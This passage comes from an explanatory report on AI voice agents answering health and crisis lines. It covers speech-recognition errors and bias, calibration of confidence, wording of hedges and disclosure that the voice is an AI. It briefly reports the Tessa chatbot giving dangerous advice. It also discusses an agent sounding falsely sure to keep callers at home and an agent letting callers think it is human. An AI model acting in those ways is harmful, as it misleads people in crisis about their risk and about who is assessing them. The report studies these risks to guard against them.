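If an AI agent wrongly judged a caller to be safe, the centre and the software company might each blame the other. The 988 definition of imminent risk depends on what the centre's staff believe, and the policy is written for a counsellor who can consult a supervisor and explain her decision afterwards. Liability is a problem even between human services. The Athena Forum's *SAMHSA releases publication "988 & 911"* reports that legal worries have slowed cooperation between 988 and 911 in some regions.

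An organisation may not know when a vendor changes its software. The National Eating Disorders Association withdrew a chatbot called Tessa after it gave dangerous advice, according to WKBW's *A multi-year project looks at how AI can help*. The association said it had not known that the company hosting Tessa had added generative AI, which meant the chatbot no longer followed the script researchers had written.

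Safeguards can also require too much effort from the person in crisis. In 2026 OpenAI added a ChatGPT feature to connect people at risk of suicide with someone they trust. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that setting it up could be difficult for someone already in crisis.

The case for an AI agent is strongest when nobody else would answer. A caller who would otherwise hang up risks less by talking to an agent that asks directly about suicide and finds a human quickly. When a counsellor is free to take the call, the evidence gives no good reason to have an AI answer first.

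### AI that reviews counsellors

Most of these objections don't apply to Lyssn's work with Protocall Services, because Lyssn's software only reviews recordings. It checks how counsellors assess suicide risk and rates their tone of voice and empathy. Protocall described a parallel project to assess how well counsellors make safety plans. Jen Bollinger, a volunteer crisis counsellor, told WKBW that the software had a place but couldn't fully replace human review, and that she expected it to work better on text conversations.

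The companies planned to start their randomised trial of the software's feedback in autumn 2023, as part of a study expected to take 18 months. FindATrial's *Using AI to enhance crisis counseling for suicide prevention*, an entry last reviewed in June 2026, gives an estimated enrolment of 50 Protocall counsellors and includes client outcomes among the trial's measures, but reports no results. Lyssn already markets its software to crisis lines, and a testimonial on its *crisis care* page describes a call-taker reviewing her empathy scores and balance of open and closed questions.

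Those scores could mislead if reflections and open questions are mainly habits of good counsellors, as the psychotherapy study suggests they might be. A weaker counsellor could then learn to say "it sounds like" more often and raise her score without helping her callers. Client outcomes therefore matter more than the scores, but a trial with about 50 counsellors may be too small to detect a modest change in those outcomes.

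## How a voice agent can estimate its own uncertainty

A voice agent can signal doubt truthfully only if it has a usable estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Without one, "I'm fairly sure" is as unrelated to the real risk of error as an "umm" that covers a slow reply. People form such estimates without trying, though not always well, but an agent's software has to calculate them.

### Where errors enter the call

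The agent may mishear a word. It may lack an answer it needs, or have two answers that contradict each other, as when a caller says her father is unconscious and then says he is asking for water. The case may be unlike any the developers tested, such as a diver whose joints ache after a flight. Or the agent may have all the facts right and still misjudge them, for example by advising rest for pain that needs an ambulance.

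Missing and contradictory answers are the easiest to catch, because ordinary software can check the record for unanswered required questions and impossible combinations of answers. Unfamiliar cases are much harder to catch. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) note in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* that neural networks tend to stay confident on data unlike their training data, and that this may be an inherent limitation. Mishearing matters because every later step depends on the words the agent heard.

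### How one misheard word changes the advice

*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz et al., 2025) gives the example of software that transcribes "there is some extra bleeding" as "there isn't some extra bleeding". Suppose a woman reports extra bleeding to an agent two days after an operation, and the software makes this error. If the protocol sends anyone with new bleeding to a doctor the same day and lets everyone else rest at home, the agent will tell her to rest at home. The language model may be very confident in this advice because it reasoned correctly from the text it received.

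This mistake barely affects word error rate, the standard measure of recognition accuracy. Word error rate is (S + D + I) ÷ N, where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words the speaker said. If the woman says 400 words and the software gets only that one wrong, the error rate is only 0.25%.

Ellis and colleagues collected 298 misheard patient remarks. Some came from real calls in which an AI agent checked on people after cataract surgery, and the rest from mock consultations with a family doctor. Two clinicians judged whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Most would not have, and word error rate was only weakly related to which ones would. *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) describes a similar problem in 480 recordings of conversations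 like those that take place before an ambulance crew arrives. A system's error rate over the whole conversation didn't always match its error rate on the symptoms.

An operator should count errors separately for the words that decide the disposition, such as negations, numbers and drug names. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) does this for sums of money. It also checks whether the agents' replies treat 18,500 as 18,000. The second check is useful because a model that processes the audio directly can interpret a number correctly even when its transcript is wrong.

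### Whose speech the software mishears

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech recognisers on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences, so differences in vocabulary couldn't affect the results. All nine made the most errors on Black speakers. The most accurate one got 8.45% of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.79% for White speakers.

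In a separate set of recordings, the largest version of Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, inserted 495 words that nobody had said into its transcripts of 511 clips of Indian-accented speech. Most were repetitive loops or small grammatical additions, but about 9% changed the meaning. In one clip, "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". Silence can also cause errors, which matters because callers often go quiet while they check on a patient. Adding a silence a quarter as long as each clip roughly quadrupled a smaller Whisper version's errors on African accents but barely changed its errors on Canadian accents.

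These speakers were reading aloud, so the gaps could be larger or smaller on a live call. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) also warns that studies in this area use inconsistent methods, which can lead to wrong conclusions. But the general pattern is common. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey, reports higher error rates for regional and non-native accents, and for children and older adults.

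There is less evidence on distress. *BERSting at the Screams* (2025), which introduces a set of distant, emotional and shouted recordings, cites research in which recognition of Telugu speech became much worse when it was emotional. *ASR for Affective Speech* (2026) found that emotion increased word substitutions, but it used synthetic voices.

Distress can also change which variety of a language someone speaks. Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan (2025), in *TRIDENT*, argue that a Jamaican professional who speaks standard English at work may shift towards Patois when her house is flooding. They cite a study in which an unmodified Whisper model had an 89% word error rate on Patois, while a smaller version further trained on Patois had 30%. An agent that understood her in a calm test call might therefore misunderstand her in an emergency.

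The largest differences involve speech disability. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on people with dysarthria, a condition in which poor control of the speech muscles makes words unclear. The best services had error rates of about 1% to 2% for mild dysarthria, but every service was above 51% for severe dysarthria. The study had only eight speakers, all with cerebral palsy or motor neurone disease, who wore headset microphones. A stroke can also slur speech, so an agent may have the most trouble understanding some of the callers who need help fastest.

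### Calibration and how to measure it

An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the dispositions to which it gives 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

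ECE = Σ (n ÷ N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in a group, N is the total number of answers, and Σ means adding up the results for all the groups. An invented agent that handled 1,000 calls might produce these figures:

| Average stated confidence | Calls | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 55% | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 80% | 300 | 76% | 0.04 | 0.012 |
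| 95% | 500 | 93% | 0.02 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.032, so the agent's stated confidence is off by about three percentage points on average, which seems good.

But suppose that ten of the 500 callers in the bottom row reported sudden weakness on one side of the body, a possible sign of stroke, and that the agent chose the right disposition for only four of them. On those calls its confidence was 55 percentage points too high. Because they make up just 1% of all calls, the agent's accuracy on them can't change the ECE by more than 0.01, so an operator who looked only at that average wouldn't notice the problem.

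The operator can instead measure calibration separately for possible strokes, chest pain and other dangerous complaints. The groups should depend on what callers reported, not on how their cases turned out. If the operator selects only the emergencies that the agent missed, even a perfectly calibrated agent will look overconfident. Rare complaints take a long time to collect. If one call in 100 involves a possible stroke, the operator needs about 30,000 calls to gather 300 of them.

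*Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) points out that ECE also treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. In triage, too much confidence in "stay at home" is usually more dangerous than too little.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that the estimate is useful. An agent that is right on 90% of calls and always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which calls it got wrong. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with a score called AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

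### Confidence in the words

Many speech recognisers give each word a confidence score. Kuhn and colleagues tested the scores from nine systems on 90 English recordings. Flagging words with low scores missed about half of the errors, and about half of the flagged words were correct. These results are optimistic because the researchers used the best cut-off for each transcript, which nobody could know during a live call.

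A word that the speech recogniser leaves out has no confidence score. If "he's not breathing properly" becomes "he's breathing properly", every word in the transcript may have a high score.

Noise makes confidence scores less reliable. When Huo and colleagues had Whisper transcribe speech with noise louder than the voice, about 11% of the words and word fragments it produced were wrong but had confidence scores above 0.7. They trained a small add-on to find these overconfident errors and lower their scores. It cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.086 to 0.036, but the scores were hardly any better at separating right words from wrong ones.

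*Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) found that confidence scores also vary with the speaker's emotion and the length of the utterance. The same cut-off could therefore differ in reliability between calm and crying callers. It might also differ between accents, but Ginjala and colleagues measured errors, not confidence scores. An operator would have to check this with recordings of its own callers.

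Galbraith and colleagues propose moving a call up the queue for a human when the speech recogniser's confidence is low and the voice shows signs of distress, since the caller may be in danger and speaking in a way the software can't follow. They have not yet tested this design on real emergency calls. It would also miss a caller whose words the recogniser misheard with high confidence.

### Confidence in the advice

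The language model can choose the wrong disposition even from a perfect transcript, so developers need a separate estimate of its uncertainty. They have four main ways to get one.

One method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. The stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Sonnet, although each model made fewer than ten mistakes. For 4% to 9% of answers, rewording the request for confidence in the same answer moved the stated confidence across an 80% cut-off.

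A developer can estimate a voice agent's uncertainty by running the model several times on the same call, with some randomness, and measuring how much the answers agree. This suits triage because dispositions come from a fixed list and are easy to count. A common measure of disagreement is entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of runs that chose each answer. If eight of ten runs choose "see a doctor today" and two choose "send an ambulance", entropy is 0.50, compared with 0 if all ten agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers. Entropy doesn't depend on what the minority answer is, so two runs that choose a pharmacy count the same as two that choose an ambulance. An operator should therefore also look at the most urgent answer.

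Agreement can also be misleading. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers to each question, and agreement among them separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet. All three extra answers repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. In a chained agent, every run reads the same transcript. If the transcript wrongly records that there is no extra bleeding, ten runs may all give the same wrong advice.

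**Reading internal signals.** As a model writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next word. Low probabilities can be a sign of doubt, but they can also mean that the model had several ways to phrase the same advice. Another option is a probe, a small program that learns to predict mistakes from the model's internal activity. Both methods are quick, but customers can't get the necessary data from many commercial models.

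A model can be trained to state its confidence. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model according to both its answer and its stated confidence, p. A correct answer earned 2p − p², and a wrong one earned −p². If the model's chance of being right is q, its average reward is 2qp − p², which is highest when p equals q. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average by stating 60% confidence, but only 0.20 by stating 100%.

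The training reduced ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy barely changed. The share of the model's wrong answers with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to write an "uncertain" marker in the middle of its reasoning, when there is still time to look something up. In a voice agent, the marker could trigger another question to the caller. Across six sets of factual questions, the marker was missing from 41% of wrong answers.

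Calibration training may help less with unfamiliar cases. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar principle and cut a Llama model's ECE from 0.480 to 0.041 on a test set of the type of question it had trained on. Averaged over that set and four unfamiliar ones, ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108, and it hardly changed on one of the unfamiliar sets. A Qwen model's average fell less, from 0.378 to 0.287. An agent trained on common complaints might likewise remain overconfident about the diver.

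All these experiments used written questions with known answers, mostly general knowledge, so the figures may not carry over to triage. The estimates also hold only if the transcript is correct. If there is a 90% chance that the key words were transcribed correctly, and the model is right 90% of the time when they were, the advice has an 81% chance of being correct and based on what the caller said.

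### Do the model's hedges match its confidence?

A developer might let the model hedge in words, such as "probably" or "I think", instead of using numerical confidence estimates. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether each hedge reflects a consistent level of confidence. They studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence in the sentences that contained it, which they measured by how often repeated answers contradicted those sentences.

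The averages for different hedges were close together and shifted between subjects. With GPT-5, a hedge's average on one set of questions was off by 0.11 when applied to similar questions, and by 0.26 when applied to a different set. Most models ranked their hedges in a fairly stable order, but much of that stability came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for one Qwen model.

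Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) found in *MetaFaith* that the wording of 16 models largely failed to match their internal confidence, and that prompting models to reflect on their own certainty improved the match by up to 61%. Training can also help. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a model trained specifically to hedge gave better confidence estimates on one set of questions than models that stated their confidence as a number or compared several answers.

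For an emergency line, it is safer to calculate the uncertainty estimate separately and use it to select an approved phrase. Developers can then check the estimate against real outcomes and separately test how callers understand the phrase.

### Models that take audio as input

A speech-to-speech model can misunderstand what it hears even though it doesn't depend on a transcript. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee, 2026) compared five ways of estimating a model's confidence in its answers, using three models that take audio as input. On four general tests of audio understanding and reasoning, checking whether ten sampled answers agreed in meaning had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.85. Methods based on word probabilities did worse, at 0.54 to 0.73. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.61 to 0.82.

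No method was reliably best when the audio didn't contain the answer, or in tests of whether the model would report sounds that weren't there. Asking one model whether its answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.89 on a set that included unanswerable questions, but 0.44 on nonexistent sounds, which is worse than guessing (0.5). Emergency calls often don't contain the answer, because the caller doesn't know it or the line breaks up.

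Kuan and colleagues found that agreement between sampled answers was generally at least as good a measure as self-checking, while Meyer and colleagues found it much worse than asking the model for a numerical confidence rating. Part of the difference may be that Meyer's team drew three samples and Kuan's drew ten, but the models and tasks also differed. An operator can't safely choose a method from these papers and would need to compare several on its own agent. None of the studies tested the strongest models available in late 2026, which may do better.

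### The time limit of a live call

A caller can't wait for an agent to sample 20 answers, the number Liu, Yona and colleagues used. Hippocratic AI, which sells voice agents for healthcare, argues in *Benchmarking Polaris 5.0* that patients don't tolerate pauses of more than three seconds before the agent speaks, and that the call breaks down. On that basis, it rules out the reasoning models Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 for live patient calls. Hippocratic AI has a faster product to sell, so the three-second limit needs independent testing. Still, a long silence could make a frightened caller think the line had gone dead.

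The sampling runs can happen at the same time, so sampling doesn't have to take ten times as long. But it uses about ten times the computing power, and the agent must wait for the slowest run. Long reasoning is harder to speed up because each step depends on the one before. Kuan and colleagues tried having models reason at length only when their first answer seemed uncertain. This used 24% to 64% as much text as reasoning at length every time. It improved accuracy on some tests, but on one test long reasoning made all three models less accurate.

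An agent could also do these calculations while the caller is busy. When a father goes to press on his daughter's rash, the software has several seconds to compare possible dispositions without making him wait. In a suspected cardiac arrest there is no such pause, but the agent doesn't need a precise estimate because the protocol's default is to start CPR.

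## What the agent should say and how it should sound

Once a voice agent has estimated its own uncertainty, it has to express it in words that a worried person can act on. Evidence from nurses, dispatchers and crisis counsellors suggests that the agent should say plainly what it doesn't know and be firm about the next step, as in "I can't tell what is causing this, so I'm getting you a nurse now."

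An agent can be justified in being firm about what to do even when the facts are very unclear. If C is the burden of sending an ambulance and L is the harm of failing to send one to a caller who needs it, sending it is the better choice whenever the chance that the caller needs it is greater than C ÷ L. If a missed heart attack is 100 times as bad as an ambulance trip, the threshold is 1%. An agent that puts the chance of a heart attack at 10% can therefore be sure that sending an ambulance is right while remaining unsure whether the caller is having a heart attack.

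In real emergency calls, callers agreed to CPR most often when call-takers announced it, which gives some support for being firm about the action. The evidence for admitting what is unknown is mostly by analogy, from doctors' safety-netting, counsellors' tentative reflections and experiments with chatbots. One result counts against it, since parents who read that a doctor was "not sure" trusted the doctor less than parents who read what the illness might be. "This could be your heart" is therefore probably a better way to express doubt than "I don't know what this is". None of this research tested phone calls in which the same sentence admitted doubt and gave a firm instruction.

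### What hedges do to people's decisions

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans yes-or-no medical questions. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions. In two of those groups, some answers began with a hedge, whether or not the answer was right. The table shows the share of questions people answered correctly.

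| What people saw | AI was right | AI was wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| Some answers with "It's not clear, but..." | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| Some answers with "I'm not sure, but..." | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges raised people's overall accuracy by about nine percentage points, mostly because fewer people followed the AI when it was wrong. Hedging with "it's not clear" produced a smaller gain, which could be due to chance. On the questions the AI got wrong, people given first-person hedges still did much worse than people who had no AI answer.

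Part of this benefit may not carry over to a phone line. When the AI said it wasn't sure, people reported using its answer less often (57% of the time, compared with 73%) and searching the internet more often (34%, compared with 23%). A man with a tight chest shouldn't spend time searching, so the agent has to tell him what to do next.

Hedging also had drawbacks. First-person hedges lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. When the AI's answer was right, people in the "it's not clear" group chose correctly 95% of the time if it didn't hedge and 83% if it did. An agent that hedges a correct instruction may likewise lead some callers not to follow it.

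Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without improving their judgement.

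Steyvers and colleagues found that people could better tell whether a model's answers were right when phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am somewhat sure" matched its internal confidence. The study simulated this by keeping only the ratings where the phrase happened to match the confidence. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. They had a better idea of when to doubt the model, but lacked the knowledge to find the right answer themselves. This is a good reason for a voice agent that admits doubt to then tell the caller what to do.

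General warnings about AI have the same weakness. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard disclaimer with cards describing the risks of language models, in an experiment with 500 people. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information, but people became no more confident about when to rely on it. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 127 papers on messages meant to arouse fear, which worked better when they told people how to respond. This supports having the agent tell callers what to do when it expresses doubt, but only by analogy, because a public warning is very different from a live call.

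### Which hedge, and in which language

Small changes in wording can greatly affect whether people rely on an AI's answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people chose to rely on the answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". The figure for "most likely" was 84%, the same as for "I am sure". The percentages are all multiples of four, so each phrase probably had only about 25 responses. Still, a nurse or an agent that says "most likely a virus" should assume that some callers will hear "a virus", and give them a warning sign to watch for.

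People also interpret the same hedge differently depending on the subject. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) reviews research in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, and a higher chance when the condition was more serious. "It's possibly your heart" may therefore sound more alarming than the agent's estimate warrants. That is tolerable when an ambulance is the right response anyway, but less so when the agent is explaining a remote risk to someone who can safely stay at home.

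Software can choose the hedge. The method in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's confidence score to match its accuracy, then looks up hedges that convey about that much confidence. A language model rewrites the answer using them. The ratings of how confident each hedge sounds also came from language models. An emergency line could use the same kind of list, but the ratings should come from people who have heard the phrases spoken.

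The agent would also need a separate list of phrases for conveying uncertainty in each language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw the opening words of an AI's answers to trivia questions, half in English and half in the other language, and decided whether to rely on each answer or look it up. People relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, and on strongly worded answers 79% of the time in Japanese and 66% in English. An agent that translates an English script word for word may therefore convey less doubt to Japanese callers.

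Leaving out the hedge also affects how much people rely on a statement. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on a plain statement even more than on one that begins with a claim of certainty.

### Confident wording, questions and missed mistakes

Confident wording can make people less likely to notice mistakes without making them trust the system more. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people an AI's reasoning about whether a pictured situation was morally acceptable. The reasoning often contained a planted error. Compared with neutral wording, phrases such as "definitely" and "without doubt" cut the odds that people reported an error by about 39%, but had almost no effect on trust or agreement.

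In a study of explanations for moral judgements, people reported an error in 69% of those that contradicted themselves, but in only 39% of those that left out something important. Triage is very different from moral judgement, but omissions are a known danger there. A caller with chest tightness may not notice that the agent never mentioned his heart.

A triage call consists largely of questions, and being asked questions can also make people check advice less carefully. In an experiment with 180 people, *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had an AI assistant recommend things like earbuds and apartments. For half the participants, it first asked two questions about their preferences. These people felt better understood and spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the recommendations, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They accepted 52% of the flawed recommendations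 unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group.

People who answered questions also accepted more of the correct recommendations, so the questions made them more accepting in general. They accepted 60% of the flawed recommendations when the mistake concerned a topic the AI had asked about, and 43% when it didn't. A caller who has answered several questions about her breathing may similarly assume that the agent got her breathing right. The agent should read back the answers that decided the disposition so that she can correct them.

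Outside experiments, people do question AI answers, at least in writing. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 exchanges from real chatbot conversations, using a language model to sort them by how the user replied. When the chatbot made a checkable claim, users asked for support or disputed it about 29% of the time. Uncertain wording was associated with slightly more requests for support relative to disputes, but the link may not be causal, and the records don't show what users looked up elsewhere. An agent still needs a good reply when a caller asks "Are you sure?" It can separate the diagnosis from the action: "Not about the cause, but I am sure you need a nurse."

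### From text to speech

All of these experiments and records used text. Listeners can't go back over a hedge as readers can, so they have to catch it the first time. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), a paper on talking maps for blind people, points out that someone who can't check a spoken answer by eye has to take it on trust. To test it, they need another device, another person or another trip, and by then the spoken answer is gone.

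*Voicing Uncertainty* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) compared uncertain information in speech and text. Its 218 participants decided whether to salt roads on 12 winter nights. Salting cost $1,000 from a fictional budget, and not salting on a freezing night cost $3,000, so salting was worthwhile once the chance of freezing reached one in three. Some participants read the forecast, while others heard a synthetic voice speak the same words. Both groups also saw a graph without a scale.

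Listeners made the best choice less often than readers, and more often left a road unsalted when the risk was high. Yet they were slightly more confident, scoring 85.5 to the readers' 82.4 on a scale from 50 to 100. The forecasts lasted about 30 seconds and contained many temperatures and percentages, and most people played them only once. So the result is better evidence against reading out a string of figures than against expressing uncertainty in a short sentence.

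### One call, four replies

Suppose a 58-year-old man rings a health advice line late in the evening and a voice agent answers. His chest has felt tight since dinner. When the agent asks whether it hurts, he says "not really". When it asks whether the tightness has spread to his arm or jaw, he says his shoulder is always bad. He says he might be sweating, but the room is warm. He moved some boxes that afternoon and thinks he has pulled a muscle.

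The caller's explanation could mislead the agent as well as him. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) tested models that take audio input and found that they followed a user's misleading suggestion most often when both the question and the suggestion were spoken. The agent shouldn't lower the urgency because of his remark about the boxes unless the protocol allows it.

In this example, the line's protocol calls for an ambulance when someone his age has chest tightness that the agent can't explain, so the action is the same in all four replies and only the wording differs.

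A fully confident reply would be "You're having a heart attack. I'm sending an ambulance." He may do as it says, but the agent doesn't know that the first sentence is true. He also has his own explanation, so he may dispute the diagnosis. If the crew finds a strained muscle, he may take the next warning less seriously. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which confident speakers lost credibility once they proved wrong, while hedged statements led to more resilient trust. The same confidence is far more dangerous if the agent settles on the harmless explanation. "You've pulled a muscle, so rest tonight" would sound just as sure, and it is what he hopes to hear.

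An agent that hedges throughout would say, "It might be your heart, so you may want to think about whether an ambulance could be a good idea." The first hedge is accurate, but the others weaken the instruction and leave the caller to decide whether he needs an ambulance, when the protocol already calls for one. Because he hopes it is only a pulled muscle, he might well wait until morning.

With a percentage, the reply becomes "There's a 15% chance that this is your heart, so I'm sending an ambulance." Microsoft's design guidance includes "I am 60% confident that..." among its examples of hedging, though it also warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with real users. On a triage call, a figure has several problems:

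- The estimate may not be good enough to quote. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that models' confidence typically separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. Some of those results come from older models, but even a high score wouldn't show that 15% is the right number for this man.
- He may hear an 85% chance that he is fine and tell the crew not to come. The people salting roads knew the costs, so they could work out when to act. He has no such threshold.
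- He may mishear the number on a poor line.

In the fourth reply, the agent is unsure of the cause but firm about the action: "I'm sending an ambulance to you now. This could be your heart, and I can't rule that out over the phone. Please unlock the front door and sit down." The caller could still take "could be" as a reason to refuse. This reply also takes longer to say than the first, and a firm voice would make a wrong disposition just as persuasive. But the agent claims no more than it knows, and the caller can follow the instruction without accepting a diagnosis. If he says it's probably a muscle, the agent can reply, "It may be, but I can't tell over the phone. The crew can check."

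On a crisis line, the agent may not know what the caller means, and it can say so and ask directly, "I'm not sure what you mean by 'done'. Are you thinking about killing yourself?" A noise complaint needs much less care, and the agent can say, "I've logged the party, but I can't say when an officer will get there."

### Rules for delivery

These rules combine the evidence with some judgement, and an operator should test them on its own callers.

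1. **Put the action first.** In an urgent call, "I'm getting you a nurse now, because I can't tell what is causing this" is safer than the reverse order. If the line breaks up or the caller stops listening, he has already heard the important part.
2. **State one uncertainty at a time.** The agent may be unsure of the cause, of a word it heard and of when the ambulance will arrive. It should check the doubtful word with a separate question before it gives advice. It can leave the arrival time until the caller asks.
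3. **Match the prosody to the words.** An instruction needs a steady pace and a falling pitch, while a guess should sound less sure. Stokes and colleagues slowed hedges to 65% of normal speed and lowered their pitch by 5%, using markup that tells the synthesiser how to speak each phrase. "I can't rule that out over the phone" is easier to deliver, because the agent is certain of that limit and can state it in a steady voice.
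4. **Use no decorative fillers.** The agent shouldn't add an "um" just to sound natural.
5. **Ask the caller to repeat the plan.** "What will you do if it gets worse before they arrive?" is a better check than "Is that clear?", which invites a yes. During a suspected cardiac arrest, the agent should skip this and start the compressions.

The explanation should also be short. Steyvers and colleagues found that extra length made readers more confident without improving their judgment. Once the operator has approved a sentence, no other model should reword it. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), readers found text more credible than the original after it had passed repeatedly between AI systems, even when the original was hedged. A second model tidying up the reply could likewise remove the doubt from "I can't rule that out".

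### Saying that the voice is an AI

Callers may not realise that they are talking to software. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people listened to recordings like those scammers might use on the phone. They couldn't reliably tell AI voices from human ones, yet often felt confident in their answers. Unless the agent says it is AI, some callers will believe that a nurse has assessed them.

That belief also changes what "I can't tell" means to a caller. From a nurse, it suggests that nobody could tell over the phone, but from an AI it could mean that a human would do better, which is a good reason to ask for one. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, about 21% of the people who saw first-person hedges attributed them to limitations of the AI itself.

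The agent should therefore briefly identify itself as an AI in its first sentence: "I'm an AI assistant, and I can get you a person. What's happening?" It should promise a person only if one is available. A first name such as Ava or Ashley doesn't tell the caller that the voice is an AI. If a caller later says "thank you, nurse", the agent should correct the mistake.

Voicing a specific doubt when it arises is more useful than opening the call with a general warning that AI can make mistakes. A general warning takes up time, and the experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that even a much fuller account of the risks may not help people decide when to rely on an answer.

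Some callers may hang up when the agent says it is an AI, perhaps most often on crisis lines. But an agent that keeps callers on the line by letting them think it is human deceives them while they are deciding how far to trust it.

### Could voiced doubt cause panic or hang-ups?

The text experiments give this worry some indirect support, since first-person hedges made people less willing to use a system. But nobody in those experiments was in an emergency, and the researchers measured attitudes, not panic or hang-ups. The hedges also came without a next step, and a caller who hears that help is already on its way may react differently. Confident wording might not calm people much, since it left trust unchanged in Park and colleagues' study.

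The agent can limit the harm from a hang-up by confirming the address and requesting the ambulance before it mentions any doubt, so that the crew will still come. Crisis lines often lack this protection, because the agent may not know where the caller is. Their operators have more reason to worry about hang-ups, and should choose words that invite the caller to keep talking.

Hiding the doubt would carry its own risk, that of false reassurance.

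### Does firmness manipulate callers?

The objection is right about a voice agent that sounds sure in order to hide weak grounds for its advice. An operator short of ambulances could use such a voice to persuade people to stay at home, and the agent can use the same tone on thousands of them.

In the chest-tightness call, the agent is right to sound firm, because even a modest chance of a heart attack justifies sending an ambulance. The agent also gives its reason, and the man can still refuse. A fair test of any firm instruction is whether the caller would still have good reason to follow it if he knew the agent's estimate and the downsides of following or ignoring it.

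"Stay at home" often fails that test, because it is good advice only if the harmless explanation is likely enough. The agent should then sound only as sure as its estimate of that likelihood justifies, and tell the caller what would change the advice. Sounding firm is easier to justify when the agent is advising more care rather than less.

Hedging every instruction can also be self-serving, because it would protect the agent's operator while leaving the caller to decide alone. A few people in Kim and colleagues' experiment suspected that the AI hedged to avoid blame.

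Some callers will refuse for good reasons that the agent doesn't know about. The agent can explain its reason once more, but it shouldn't claim to be more certain of the diagnosis than it is to persuade them.

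## When to transfer the call to a human, and how

When a voice agent can't safely handle a call, it needs to pass the caller to someone who can. But each transfer occupies a call-taker whom another caller may need, so the agent needs a rule for when the risk is high enough to justify one.

### The basic rule

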